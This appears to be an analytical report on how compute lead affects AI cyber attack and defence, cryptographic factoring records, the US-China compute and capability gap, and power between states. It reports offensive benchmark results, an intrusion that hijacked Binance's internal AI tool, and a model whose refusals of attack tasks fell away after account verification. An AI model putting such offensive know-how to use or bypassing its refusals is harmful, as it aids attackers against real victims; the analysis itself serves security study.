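Success against opponents that don't adapt also poorly predicted success against those that do. GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of the eight models when they played each other. But when models climbed a ladder of 264 fixed human-written warriors, it reached number 260, while GPT-5 reached only number 201. Each score was the best of five attempts, so luck may explain some of the difference.

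## Measurements and incidents in computer security

Hackers and security teams use AI agents for different jobs, so measuring how much compute helps each side requires separate tests. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran the same models on a set of attack tasks and a set of defence tasks and recorded what the attempts cost.

The attack tasks were the 39 challenges of Cybench, which come from hacking competitions. The agent works in an isolated test environment and must find a hidden string of text. The defence tasks were 31 questions from BOTS v1, a public training exercise by the software company Splunk. A fictional company has had its website defaced and been infected with ransomware, and the agent searches its logs to work out what happened. Correct answers are worth up to 10,300 points in total, minus deductions for hints.

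Agents tried each task three times, and most runs had a limit of $2.10 per attempt. To see how spending affected success, the researchers rescored the finished attempts, counting any that cost more than $0.80 as failures.

| Model | Attack tasks solved, $0.80 limit | Full budget | Defence points earned, $0.80 limit | Full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
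| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

The larger budget helped Opus and DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, a great deal on attack but little or not at all on defence. Doubling DeepSeek's limit again, to $4.20, raised its defence score by less than a point, which could be chance. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on attack. A fourth model's attack budget was too small to show an effect.

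Kassianik and colleagues think an attacking agent uses extra money to recover from false starts, while a defending agent often spends it on more searches after missing the important clue. DeepSeek made about 48 searches and other tool calls per attempt at a defence question, while Opus made six or seven and scored 21 points higher. On attack, persistence helped, and DeepSeek was still solving challenges after 800 tool calls.

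Attack and defence were both cheap. GPT-5.5 solved attack challenges for $1.16 each, and Opus earned defence points for $2.98 per thousand. The defence figure leaves out the cost of the computers that store the logs and of the time staff would need to check the answers.

### Whether the attack and defence tasks are comparable

Part of the contrast arises because neither score can exceed 100%. Opus already had 91% of the defence points at $0.80, so it could gain at most 9 percentage points. Odds give a fairer comparison, if the share of points is treated as a chance of success. The full budget multiplied Opus's odds by 2.3 on attack and 1.5 on defence, DeepSeek's by 2.0 and 1.0, and GPT-5.5's by about 1.5 on both. The larger budget still helped attack more than defence for two of the three models, but the gap is smaller than it appears from the raw scores.

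Splunk published the defence exercise in 2017, so the models may also have remembered some of the answers and not needed a larger budget to find them. When the researchers gave the models only the questions, with no logs to search, Opus still earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%.

Defence scores also varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 91% of the points in one run and 79% in another about ten days later, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Nobody knows how much the verification affected the score. The drop was larger than any gain in defence scores from extra spending.

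The jobs differ in how easy it is to recognise success. An agent that finds the hidden string usually knows it has won, so it can keep trying until something works. An investigator gets no such signal and can be confidently wrong. Extra compute should help most where an agent can check its own results, which includes some defence work, such as searching one's own software for flaws. The study didn't test such work, so it is good evidence about investigating past break-ins but weak evidence about defence in general.

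Neither test had a live opponent. In an *attack/defence* competition, every team runs the same systems and scores points both for breaking into the others' and for keeping its own secure and working. A team that switches off a vulnerable service therefore loses points. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held such a contest for seven fully automatic systems in 2016, but it gave all the teams equal hardware. A similar contest with unequal budgets could measure decisiveness in computer security, as Jones measured it for Hex.

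### Larger budgets for attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested much larger budgets, though only for attack. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two mock networks, with a 32-step attack on a company's network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and AISI saw no sign of it levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. If that trend continued, the same gain again would take a billion tokens.

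In tests with the security company Irregular, AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. A side with more chips therefore benefits most if it also has a recent model.

AISI also found that the compute an agent needs for a task grows in proportion to the time a skilled human would take, so a ten-hour job would need about ten times as many tokens as a one-hour job. The length of task that the best models can finish with 80% reliability has been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year, according to a February 2026 AISI estimate quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. With later models, task length has grown even faster than the February estimate.

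These two findings give a rough exchange rate between compute and time. Completing a task twice as long takes either twice the tokens or a model about five months newer. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed models in this field, so an attacker with an open-weight model would need about two and a half times the tokens for the same task. The true figure is probably higher, because older models use a large token budget less efficiently.

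Compute can also replace skill. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, concluded that the AI agents of April 2026 made offensive capabilities available to many more people, including those without expertise. In an earlier RAND study, people had struggled with such tasks even with AI help, and the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. This change helps poorly resourced attackers most, since states could already hire experts.

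### What defenders can do that attackers can't

A software company can read its own source code, test a program before anyone else has it and write one fix for all its users. An outside attacker often has to work from the finished program. If both sides search equally hard, the company should find more flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests it could eventually find nearly all of them.

Reviewing the code doesn't guarantee this, however. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes how the Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to check the software of its Coldcard, a device that stores bitcoin. The tools missed a flaw in how components interacted, and thieves later used that flaw to steal more than $100 million. The case doesn't show how many other flaws the review caught.

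Fixing a flaw everywhere is also harder than fixing it once. A company that runs its software on its own servers can replace it within hours, but a hospital may depend on a scanner whose maker no longer issues updates. Even where an update exists, customers install it at different speeds, and its release alerts attackers to the flaw. If the share of users without the update halves every 30 days, half of users are protected by the time attackers exploit the flaw if that takes 30 days, but only about 2% are if AI cuts it to one day.

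Defenders have also relied on a shortage of skilled attackers. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that most defences assume sophisticated attacks need rare expertise and a lot of time, which limits how many targets anyone can attack. The position paper *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* adds that automated attackers can make money with very low success rates. If an attempt costs $10 and a success brings in $5,000, an attacker breaks even by succeeding once in 500 attempts. At that rate, defenders would stop 99.8% of attempts, but an attacker who tried 10,000 targets once each would still break into about 20.

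### The Binance theft

Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange with ample resources for defense, said it used more than 100 AI models in its anti-fraud controls. In May 2026 it said these systems had prevented $10.5 billion in losses to its users, according to The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026). Its research arm had estimated that AI was twice as good at exploiting weaknesses as at detecting attacks.

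On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from the exchange Binance. By Binance's account, they had spent months preparing, using methods that included a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the thieves compromised engineers' computers, then used one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the systems that controlled its wallets. The withdrawals went on for nearly four hours. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers.

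In the contest success functions in earlier sections, each side's resources help only that side. In the Binance theft, the defender's internal AI tool became useful to the attacker. Such a tool saves staff time because it can reach many systems, but anyone who takes it over can reach them too. Each one a company adds may therefore increase both the company's productivity and the damage a successful intruder can do. The security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element in the theft and that none of the other steps needed AI.

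Binance's wealth helped it recover from a loss that a smaller exchange might not have survived. Radar Digital puts the funds blocked after the theft at $2.85 billion, about 45% of the total. According to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026), co-chief executive Richard Teng said the company had replenished 98% of the affected assets. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance also rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials.

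A single theft can't show how often rich defenders lose, especially since thefts of this size make the news and failed attempts rarely do. Most of the details also come from the victim, which has reason to describe its attackers as patient and sophisticated.

### Factoring and key length

In cryptography, a defender can vastly increase the computation an attack needs while adding little to its own. RSA, a widely used encryption method, starts with two large prime numbers. Anyone can encrypt a message with their product, N, but decrypting it requires the primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from N, called *factoring*, is very hard if N is large enough.

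With the best known method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, the work needed to factor N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The work the key's owner does to decrypt a message grows only about as fast as the cube of the key's length. The table compares the two, with a key of 896 bits (binary digits) as the baseline.

| Key length in bits | Attacker's work | Owner's work per message |
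|---|---|---|
| 829 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| 896 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 2,048 | 35 billion | 12 |
| 3,072 | 1.3 × 10^17 | 40 |

Lengthening a key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the owner's work by eight and the attacker's by about a billion, an increase that few compute advantages could offset.

The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Hall reports in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that a member of the team behind the 2020 record expected this to take about three times as much computation. Early reports suggested that Lu had not used AI, but kjfriedo later credited graphics chips and AI agents in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*.

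Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips, and that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to about 1,100 chips running continuously for the ten days. Many of those chips would otherwise have been idle, so Claude's main contribution was to let Weis use compute that Anthropic already had.

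By the formula, the new record took only about seven times as much work as the 2020 record. At the same efficiency, a 1,024-bit key would take about 900 GPU-years, or a month on 10,000 GPUs. Large technology companies and many states could afford that, though the last stage of the calculation is hard to divide among many machines. A 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years. Even with a million times the compute Weis used, an attacker could factor numbers of only up to about 1,480 bits.

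The defender gets this protection only by switching to longer keys, and some old systems still use 1,024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, have since found cheaper ways to factor these keys and to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against these methods.

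### What a new algorithm changes

Longer keys work so well because the attacker's work grows much faster than the owner's. A better algorithm can remove this advantage. If someone found a way to factor numbers with work proportional to the cube of the key's length, doubling the length would multiply both sides' work by eight. The owner could no longer use longer keys to keep out an attacker with far more computing power, and the ratio of their resources would matter again. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would have roughly this effect on RSA, but it needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built.

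Governments and companies are therefore moving to *post-quantum* cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. Much of it relies on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic gave a group of cryptographers a new quantum algorithm for attacking some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that if designers scaled up the current standards in a certain way, security would grow much more slowly than experts had believed.

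In a simplified example, an attack on a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, so doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by 2^256. If a new attack takes n^(log₂ n) steps, the same doubling raises the work only from 2^64 to 2^81, a factor of about 131,000. The defender still gains by increasing n, but far less than before.

The attack is far from practical. CIRG estimates that breaking even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, many more than older attacks need. The group expects improvements but doesn't know whether they will ever threaten systems in use. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that their owners can replace a broken method quickly.

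### Giving defenders the first use of strong models

A defender can replace a broken method only if it learns of the weakness in time. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on December 5 that each had, while testing unreleased models, discovered mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography now used on the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice research and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies told the government first, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

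A lead in AI can help defence in this way because the developers of the best models can look for weaknesses before anyone else has equally good tools. The statement suggests roughly how long a head start defenders need. Both companies had planned to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Even these two companies need months, and few organisations have as much money, skill and advance knowledge.

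Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the head start is long enough, since a rival laboratory might already have found the same weaknesses. Replacing the cryptography also doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already copied and can decrypt later.

Another approach is to let verified users do security work that a model refuses to do for others. Kassianik and colleagues ran tests before and after OpenAI verified their account, which gives a rough measure of the effect. GPT-5.6 Sol at first refused 106 of 117 attempts at the attack tasks and solved 9% of the challenges. After verification it solved 87%, a far larger change than extra spending produced in the study. Verification may not explain the whole increase, because other conditions could have changed too, and a smaller version of the model did slightly worse the second time.

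Such restrictions give defenders an advantage only if attackers have no comparable model. DeepSeek v4 Flash, which anyone can download, refused none of the attack tasks and solved 86% of them.

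## What a compute lead has bought so far

A large lead in compute should lead to better models, more work done with them, or both. The United States and China provide the closest thing to a *natural experiment* on this, in which events outside the researchers' control change one factor. American export controls have limited China's supply of chips since 2022, while laboratories in both countries read the same papers and build similar models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that offers a downloadable model, has fewer chips than the leading American laboratories.

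The effect of the export controls on China is hard to isolate. American laboratories also earn more and attract more researchers, Chinese companies have found ways around the controls, and nobody can observe how China would have done without them.

### How much more compute the United States has

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated in December 2026 that the United States has about eight times China's AI compute, and that the top five American developers have about ten times as much as the top five Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to trace where chips end up, reports that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. Dan Wang's essay for the Hoover Institution, *America and China*,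 also gives seven to one, and Parrack estimated nine to one.

Customs records show where chips go but not who uses them. Chips that a Chinese company rents in another country don't count as China's, and smugglers try to keep their chips out of the records.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the compute at one of China's largest AI sites. They identified the cooling units on satellite images and used the amount of heat the units could remove to estimate how much power the computers could use. They used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips the company had installed, assuming four months between sale and use. The three buildings in operation probably hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

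A 910C does about three quarters as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, so the Horinger site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power, or about eight times as much if Horinger is at the top of its range. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

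New production is even more unequal. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, they add up to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The ratio of American to Chinese compute is lower, since China still has foreign chips and American companies aren't Nvidia's only customers, but it will probably rise if China has to rely on its own factories.

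The ratio can also be expressed as a time lag. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If American compute grew at that rate, China now has about as much as the United States had 21 months ago.

### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

Estimated gaps in capability are much shorter, mostly between three and nine months. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of the gap between the countries and estimates of the gap between open and closed models often compare the same systems.

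*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores old and new models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day the public could use a closed model at least as good. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3.

The model hadn't changed in those 29 days. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, so the estimate depends on the date it is made. In July 2026, just after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts were talking about a lag of "weeks". By Raschka's method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

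One of the highest estimates is a forecast. Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying. Wang's estimate of six to nine months describes the current gap, but it compares laboratories rather than particular open-weight models. A report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

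The gap also depends on the skill. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British institute AISI, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed model from June on three simulated networks. Kimi was therefore four to five months behind at hacking when its weights came out, but only two months behind on Raschka's general index.

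AISI estimates that the gap in hacking ability was six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026, and has broadly held since. A model several months old can still do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users.

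In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, with Elo-style ratings of 1,503 and 1,464. A lead of that size means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the lead was 2.7%, which can make the gap look tiny. That figure is 39 divided by 1,464, and it is meaningless because only the difference between two such ratings can be interpreted.

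The gap between open and closed models has also moved in cycles. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a leading laboratory jumped ahead with an advance, and others worked out how it had done so. Open models matched the first closed model of each new era in about half the time it had taken in the previous one. Three eras give only two halvings, which is very little data for a trend. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than catching up with the current leader, which can start another cycle with a new advance.

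Comparing open-weight models suggests that a company's wealth doesn't determine how good its model is. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind the closed models when it was released on December 1. Amazon has far more money and chips than Moonshot, but it also has cloud customers to serve and could choose how much to invest in Ergo.

### Why the gap is so short

A lag of several months is less surprising than it seems. Suppose, as in the earlier example of two growing rivals, that each side's effective compute grows 11.4-fold a year. If the leader has r times as much, the follower's lag in years is

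ln r / ln 11.4

An eightfold compute advantage corresponds to a lag of about ten months. But individual laboratories build the models, and Parrack estimates that the American advantage at that level is only about 3.5 times. That corresponds to a lag of about six months, in the middle of the estimates. A three-month lag would imply an advantage of 1.8 times in effective compute. If the shorter estimates are right, Chinese laboratories are getting more from their chips than the 3.5-fold ratio implies, or using resources that it leaves out.

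Published methods are one such resource, because a follower can avoid the leader's failed experiments and use its compute on what is known to work. Even when a laboratory keeps a method secret, rivals can see from its products that something is possible and often find clues about how to do it.

Chinese laboratories can also train their models on a leader's outputs, which is called *distillation*. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer's model can then learn from good solutions without the compute needed to discover them. Some of the compute behind the Chinese model is in effect American, and estimates of the ratio between the two countries count it as American. Distillation is more useful for following a leader than for overtaking it, because the model that supplies the answers has to exist first.

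Access to foreign chips has the same effect. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI judged that smugglers had probably brought tens of thousands of Nvidia chips into China. Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres just outside the country, as Parekh (2026) describes in the newsletter essay *AI*.

Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that limited compute and capital were among the reasons why Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. DeepSeek published this design, so richer laboratories can use it too. Efficiency therefore explains a short gap only where Chinese laboratories have more efficient methods or use them more.

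The tests themselves can make the gap look smaller, because scores converge on any test with a maximum score. Cloutier and colleagues point out that every benchmark belongs to a particular period. Developers improve their scores until nearly all the good models do well, and then everyone moves on to a harder test. A comparison late in a benchmark's life will show a small gap even if the leader has moved far ahead at something the test doesn't measure.

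### What the estimates leave out

Raschka compared only publicly available models, and noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic and OpenAI recently found weaknesses in cryptography while testing unreleased models. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, but a laboratory with more chips can more easily train a model that it doesn't sell, which rivals then can't buy or distil.

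Models with similar test scores can also differ in reliability, which matters over a long task. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to The Next Web. Yet Cloutier and colleagues write, probably with some exaggeration, that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue, so the gap in reliability may have narrowed.

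The estimates also leave out how many copies of a model its owner can run. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. This revenue gap is much closer to the gap in compute than to the small gap in test scores. Lower prices also reduce Chinese revenue, so a shortage of chips can't explain the whole gap.

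### Better models and more copies

An invented example can separate the two advantages. Suppose the United States can run nine copies of its best model for every copy China can run of its own, and the Chinese model is six months behind. Suppose also that the American model finishes 24-hour tasks 80% of the time, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 4.7 months, as in AISI's February estimate for hacking. The Chinese model would then finish tasks of about ten hours 80% of the time.

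If the risk of failure is the same in every hour, a copy finishes a job of L hours with probability

0.8^(L/T)

where T is 24 for the newer model and 10 for the older one. The table shows how many jobs each side finishes if every copy attempts one.

| Side | 1-hour jobs finished | 100-hour jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| United States: 900 copies of the newer model | 892 | 355 |
| China: 100 copies of the older model | 98 | 11 |
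| China after stealing the newer model: 100 copies | 99 | 39 |
| China with as many chips as the United States: 900 copies of the older model | 880 | 97 |

On short jobs, the American advantage comes almost entirely from running more copies. China would finish one more job if it stole the newer model, and nearly 800 more if it matched the American supply of chips. On 100-hour jobs, the better model also matters. The United States finishes 33 times as many of these jobs because it runs nine times as many copies and its model succeeds 3.7 times as often. On jobs longer than about 170 hours, the better model would matter more than the ninefold lead in copies.

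The advantage also depends on what the jobs are for. If 355 finished jobs are 355 working pieces of software, the United States gets 33 times as much software. But if all the copies are looking for the same proof or the same flaw in a program, one success is enough, and China has about 11. The calculation also assumes that someone can tell which attempts succeeded. Without an easy way to check, China couldn't readily separate its 11 successes from its 89 failures.

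A country can increase its advantage in copies by using a smaller share of its compute for research. Parrack calculates that if the United States had nine times China's compute, and matched the amount China used for research when China put in half its total, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for running models. Taking China's total as one unit, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China would have 0.5.

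Moonshot got more copies of its model another way, by publishing it. Other companies can run Kimi K3 on their own chips, so the model can spread much further than Moonshot's data centres would allow. These copies would be less useful to China in a conflict between states, because whoever owns the chips controls the copies, and many of those owners are American.

### How to judge the export controls

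Supporters of the controls focus on hardware. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. It puts the best American chips at about five times the power of Huawei's best, rising to seventeen times in 2027. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that chips were the main difficulty. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in an interview quoted by TIME.

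Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei shows how the controls work. An AI chip needs very fast memory (HBM) to keep its processor supplied with data. China makes little HBM, so half of the chips Huawei is expected to produce in 2026 use slower memory. These chips are best suited to reading a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but moves less data. Huawei keeps its fast memory for chips that write the answer. Another 430,000 of its 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

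Restrictions on chipmaking machines limit the processors too. Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's can. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, which takes more electricity. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. China can probably supply the power. Wang reports that it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States.

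Critics argue that the controls have encouraged China to become independent. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that Chinese chip production sped up after the controls began, and suggests that scarcity probably led to many of the efficient methods that Chinese laboratories have published. The timing fits the critics' argument, but China was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2022. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* accepts that controls may buy time, but argues that they can't replace investment in education, research and foreign talent.

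Critics can also point to Chinese models that run on Chinese chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a stronger claim from 2025, when an executive at Huawei, which has an interest in promoting the chips it sells, said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions.

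Running a model on Huawei's chips is easier than training a leading one on them. A company can divide its customers' requests among separate groups of chips, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips to work together, and one slow or faulty part can delay the rest. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, China can train large models without Nvidia, though perhaps not as cheaply or as well as the American leaders.

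IFP argues that selling American chips to China would give away the main American advantage. Supporters of such sales say they would take customers from Huawei and leave it with less money to improve. But *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei can't meet demand at home, so losing a few customers would hardly slow it down.

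TIME cites an estimate that rules announced in January 2026 could give Chinese companies access to 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so those chips would equal the computing power of everything Huawei is expected to make this year. IFP calculated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly made compute as China in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

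By the formula for the follower's lag, halving a compute advantage shortens the lead in model quality by only about 3.4 months, but it also halves the advantage in how many copies can be run. If the controls keep the American advantage at eight to one instead of four to one, the American lead in model quality is a few months longer, and the United States can run twice as many AI workers for each Chinese one. Test scores alone will therefore understate the effect of the controls if the number of copies turns out to matter.

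Their full effect may also come late, because Chinese laboratories have been using stockpiled parts, foreign chips and distillation, which means training on American models' outputs. According to Parekh, the US government and American laboratories moved to cut off smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in November 2026. Parekh expects the American lead to grow from 3–6 months to 9 months. If it stays near three months, Chinese laboratories probably depended on these sources less than American officials thought, or have found new ones. If it grows, it will be hard to tell which of the three mattered most, because the measures against them came at the same time.

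## Whether a lead in AI would give power over rival states

A country that leads in AI has power over its rivals only if it can use the lead to defeat them or make them give way. No war has yet tested this for advanced AI, so the closest evidence comes from past wars between very unequal opponents.

### How often the stronger side won

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguin-Toft studied 200 wars between 1800 and 2003. He measured a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and included only wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the opponent's. The stronger side won 71.5% of these wars.

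The stronger side's success rate fell over time. The last column of the table converts each rate into a decisiveness exponent for the ratio formula, assuming that the stronger side always had exactly ten times its opponent's power before the halving. In some cases it had more, so the true exponents are probably lower.

| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 0.9 |
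| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 0.6 |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 0.3 |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | about 0 |

Multiplying population by soldiers exaggerates the gap between the sides. A side with ten times the power on this scale might have only 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers. Counting soldiers alone would roughly double the exponents. The fall from 30 wins in 34 wars to 21 in 43 is too large to be chance, but the last step, from 28 in 43 to 21 in 43, could be.

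Arreguin-Toft thinks strategy explains these results better than power does. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one attacks its will to fight, as guerrillas do. In his data, stronger sides won about three quarters of wars when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but fewer than four in ten when their strategies differed.

Other explanations have different implications for AI. During the Cold War, the superpowers armed each other's weaker opponents, so some of these wars were less unequal than they looked. If this aid explains the trend, a leader in AI could still expect to beat an isolated opponent. If people have instead become less willing to accept foreign rule, better weapons may not help much. Arreguin-Toft also considers whether democracies fight such wars less ruthlessly than authoritarian states, but he doubts it, partly because both kinds of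 government change how they rule during a war.

The sample leaves out cases where the stronger state got what it wanted without a war. Denmark surrendered to Germany within hours in 1940, and many weaker states have made concessions without fighting. A weak state that does fight often has some reason to think it can win. The record of wars therefore probably understates what a stronger side can obtain. The weaker side also gains less when it wins. North Vietnam got American forces to leave, but it gained no power over the United States.

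Counting people and soldiers can also be misleading because a large, poor country uses up most of what it produces. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that a measure of power should subtract what a country spends on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. To approximate this simply, he multiplied GDP by GDP per person, which equals population times the square of GDP per person. Doubling GDP per person therefore counts as much as quadrupling the population.

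In an invented example loosely based on Britain and China in the mid-nineteenth century, one country has 30 million people who each produce $3,000 a year, and the other has 400 million who each produce $600. The larger country has 2.7 times the GDP, but the smaller one has 1.9 times the power on Beckley's measure. Britain won both Opium Wars against China. Beckley found that his measure predicted the results of great powers' wars and disputes over 200 years better than measures that don't subtract such costs. But rich countries also tend to have better technology, training and government, so his result can't show which of these advantages wins wars.

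Neither study covers a full-scale war between nuclear-armed great powers, because there hasn't been one. Arreguin-Toft also treats technology as a multiplier of power and leaves it out of his measure. A very large technological gap can matter more than numbers. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men. People who expect AI to decide wars have a gap like this in mind.

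### From compute to weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a decisive strategic advantage in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His argument has four steps:

1. A country with enough compute automates AI research and uses it to build superintelligence.
2. Billions of AI scientists and engineers then work on military technology, and achieve a century of progress in less than a decade.
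3. Robot factories produce the new weapons in enormous numbers, while the economy grows by tens of percent a year.
4. The country can then destroy a rival's armed forces, including its nuclear weapons, without serious losses of its own.

The first step relies on AI speeding up AI research. There is some evidence that this happens, but no proof that the process can sustain itself. The second step turns a short lead into a long one. If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of progress at the old pace. Aschenbrenner thinks the American-led coalition had a lead of about that size over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991.

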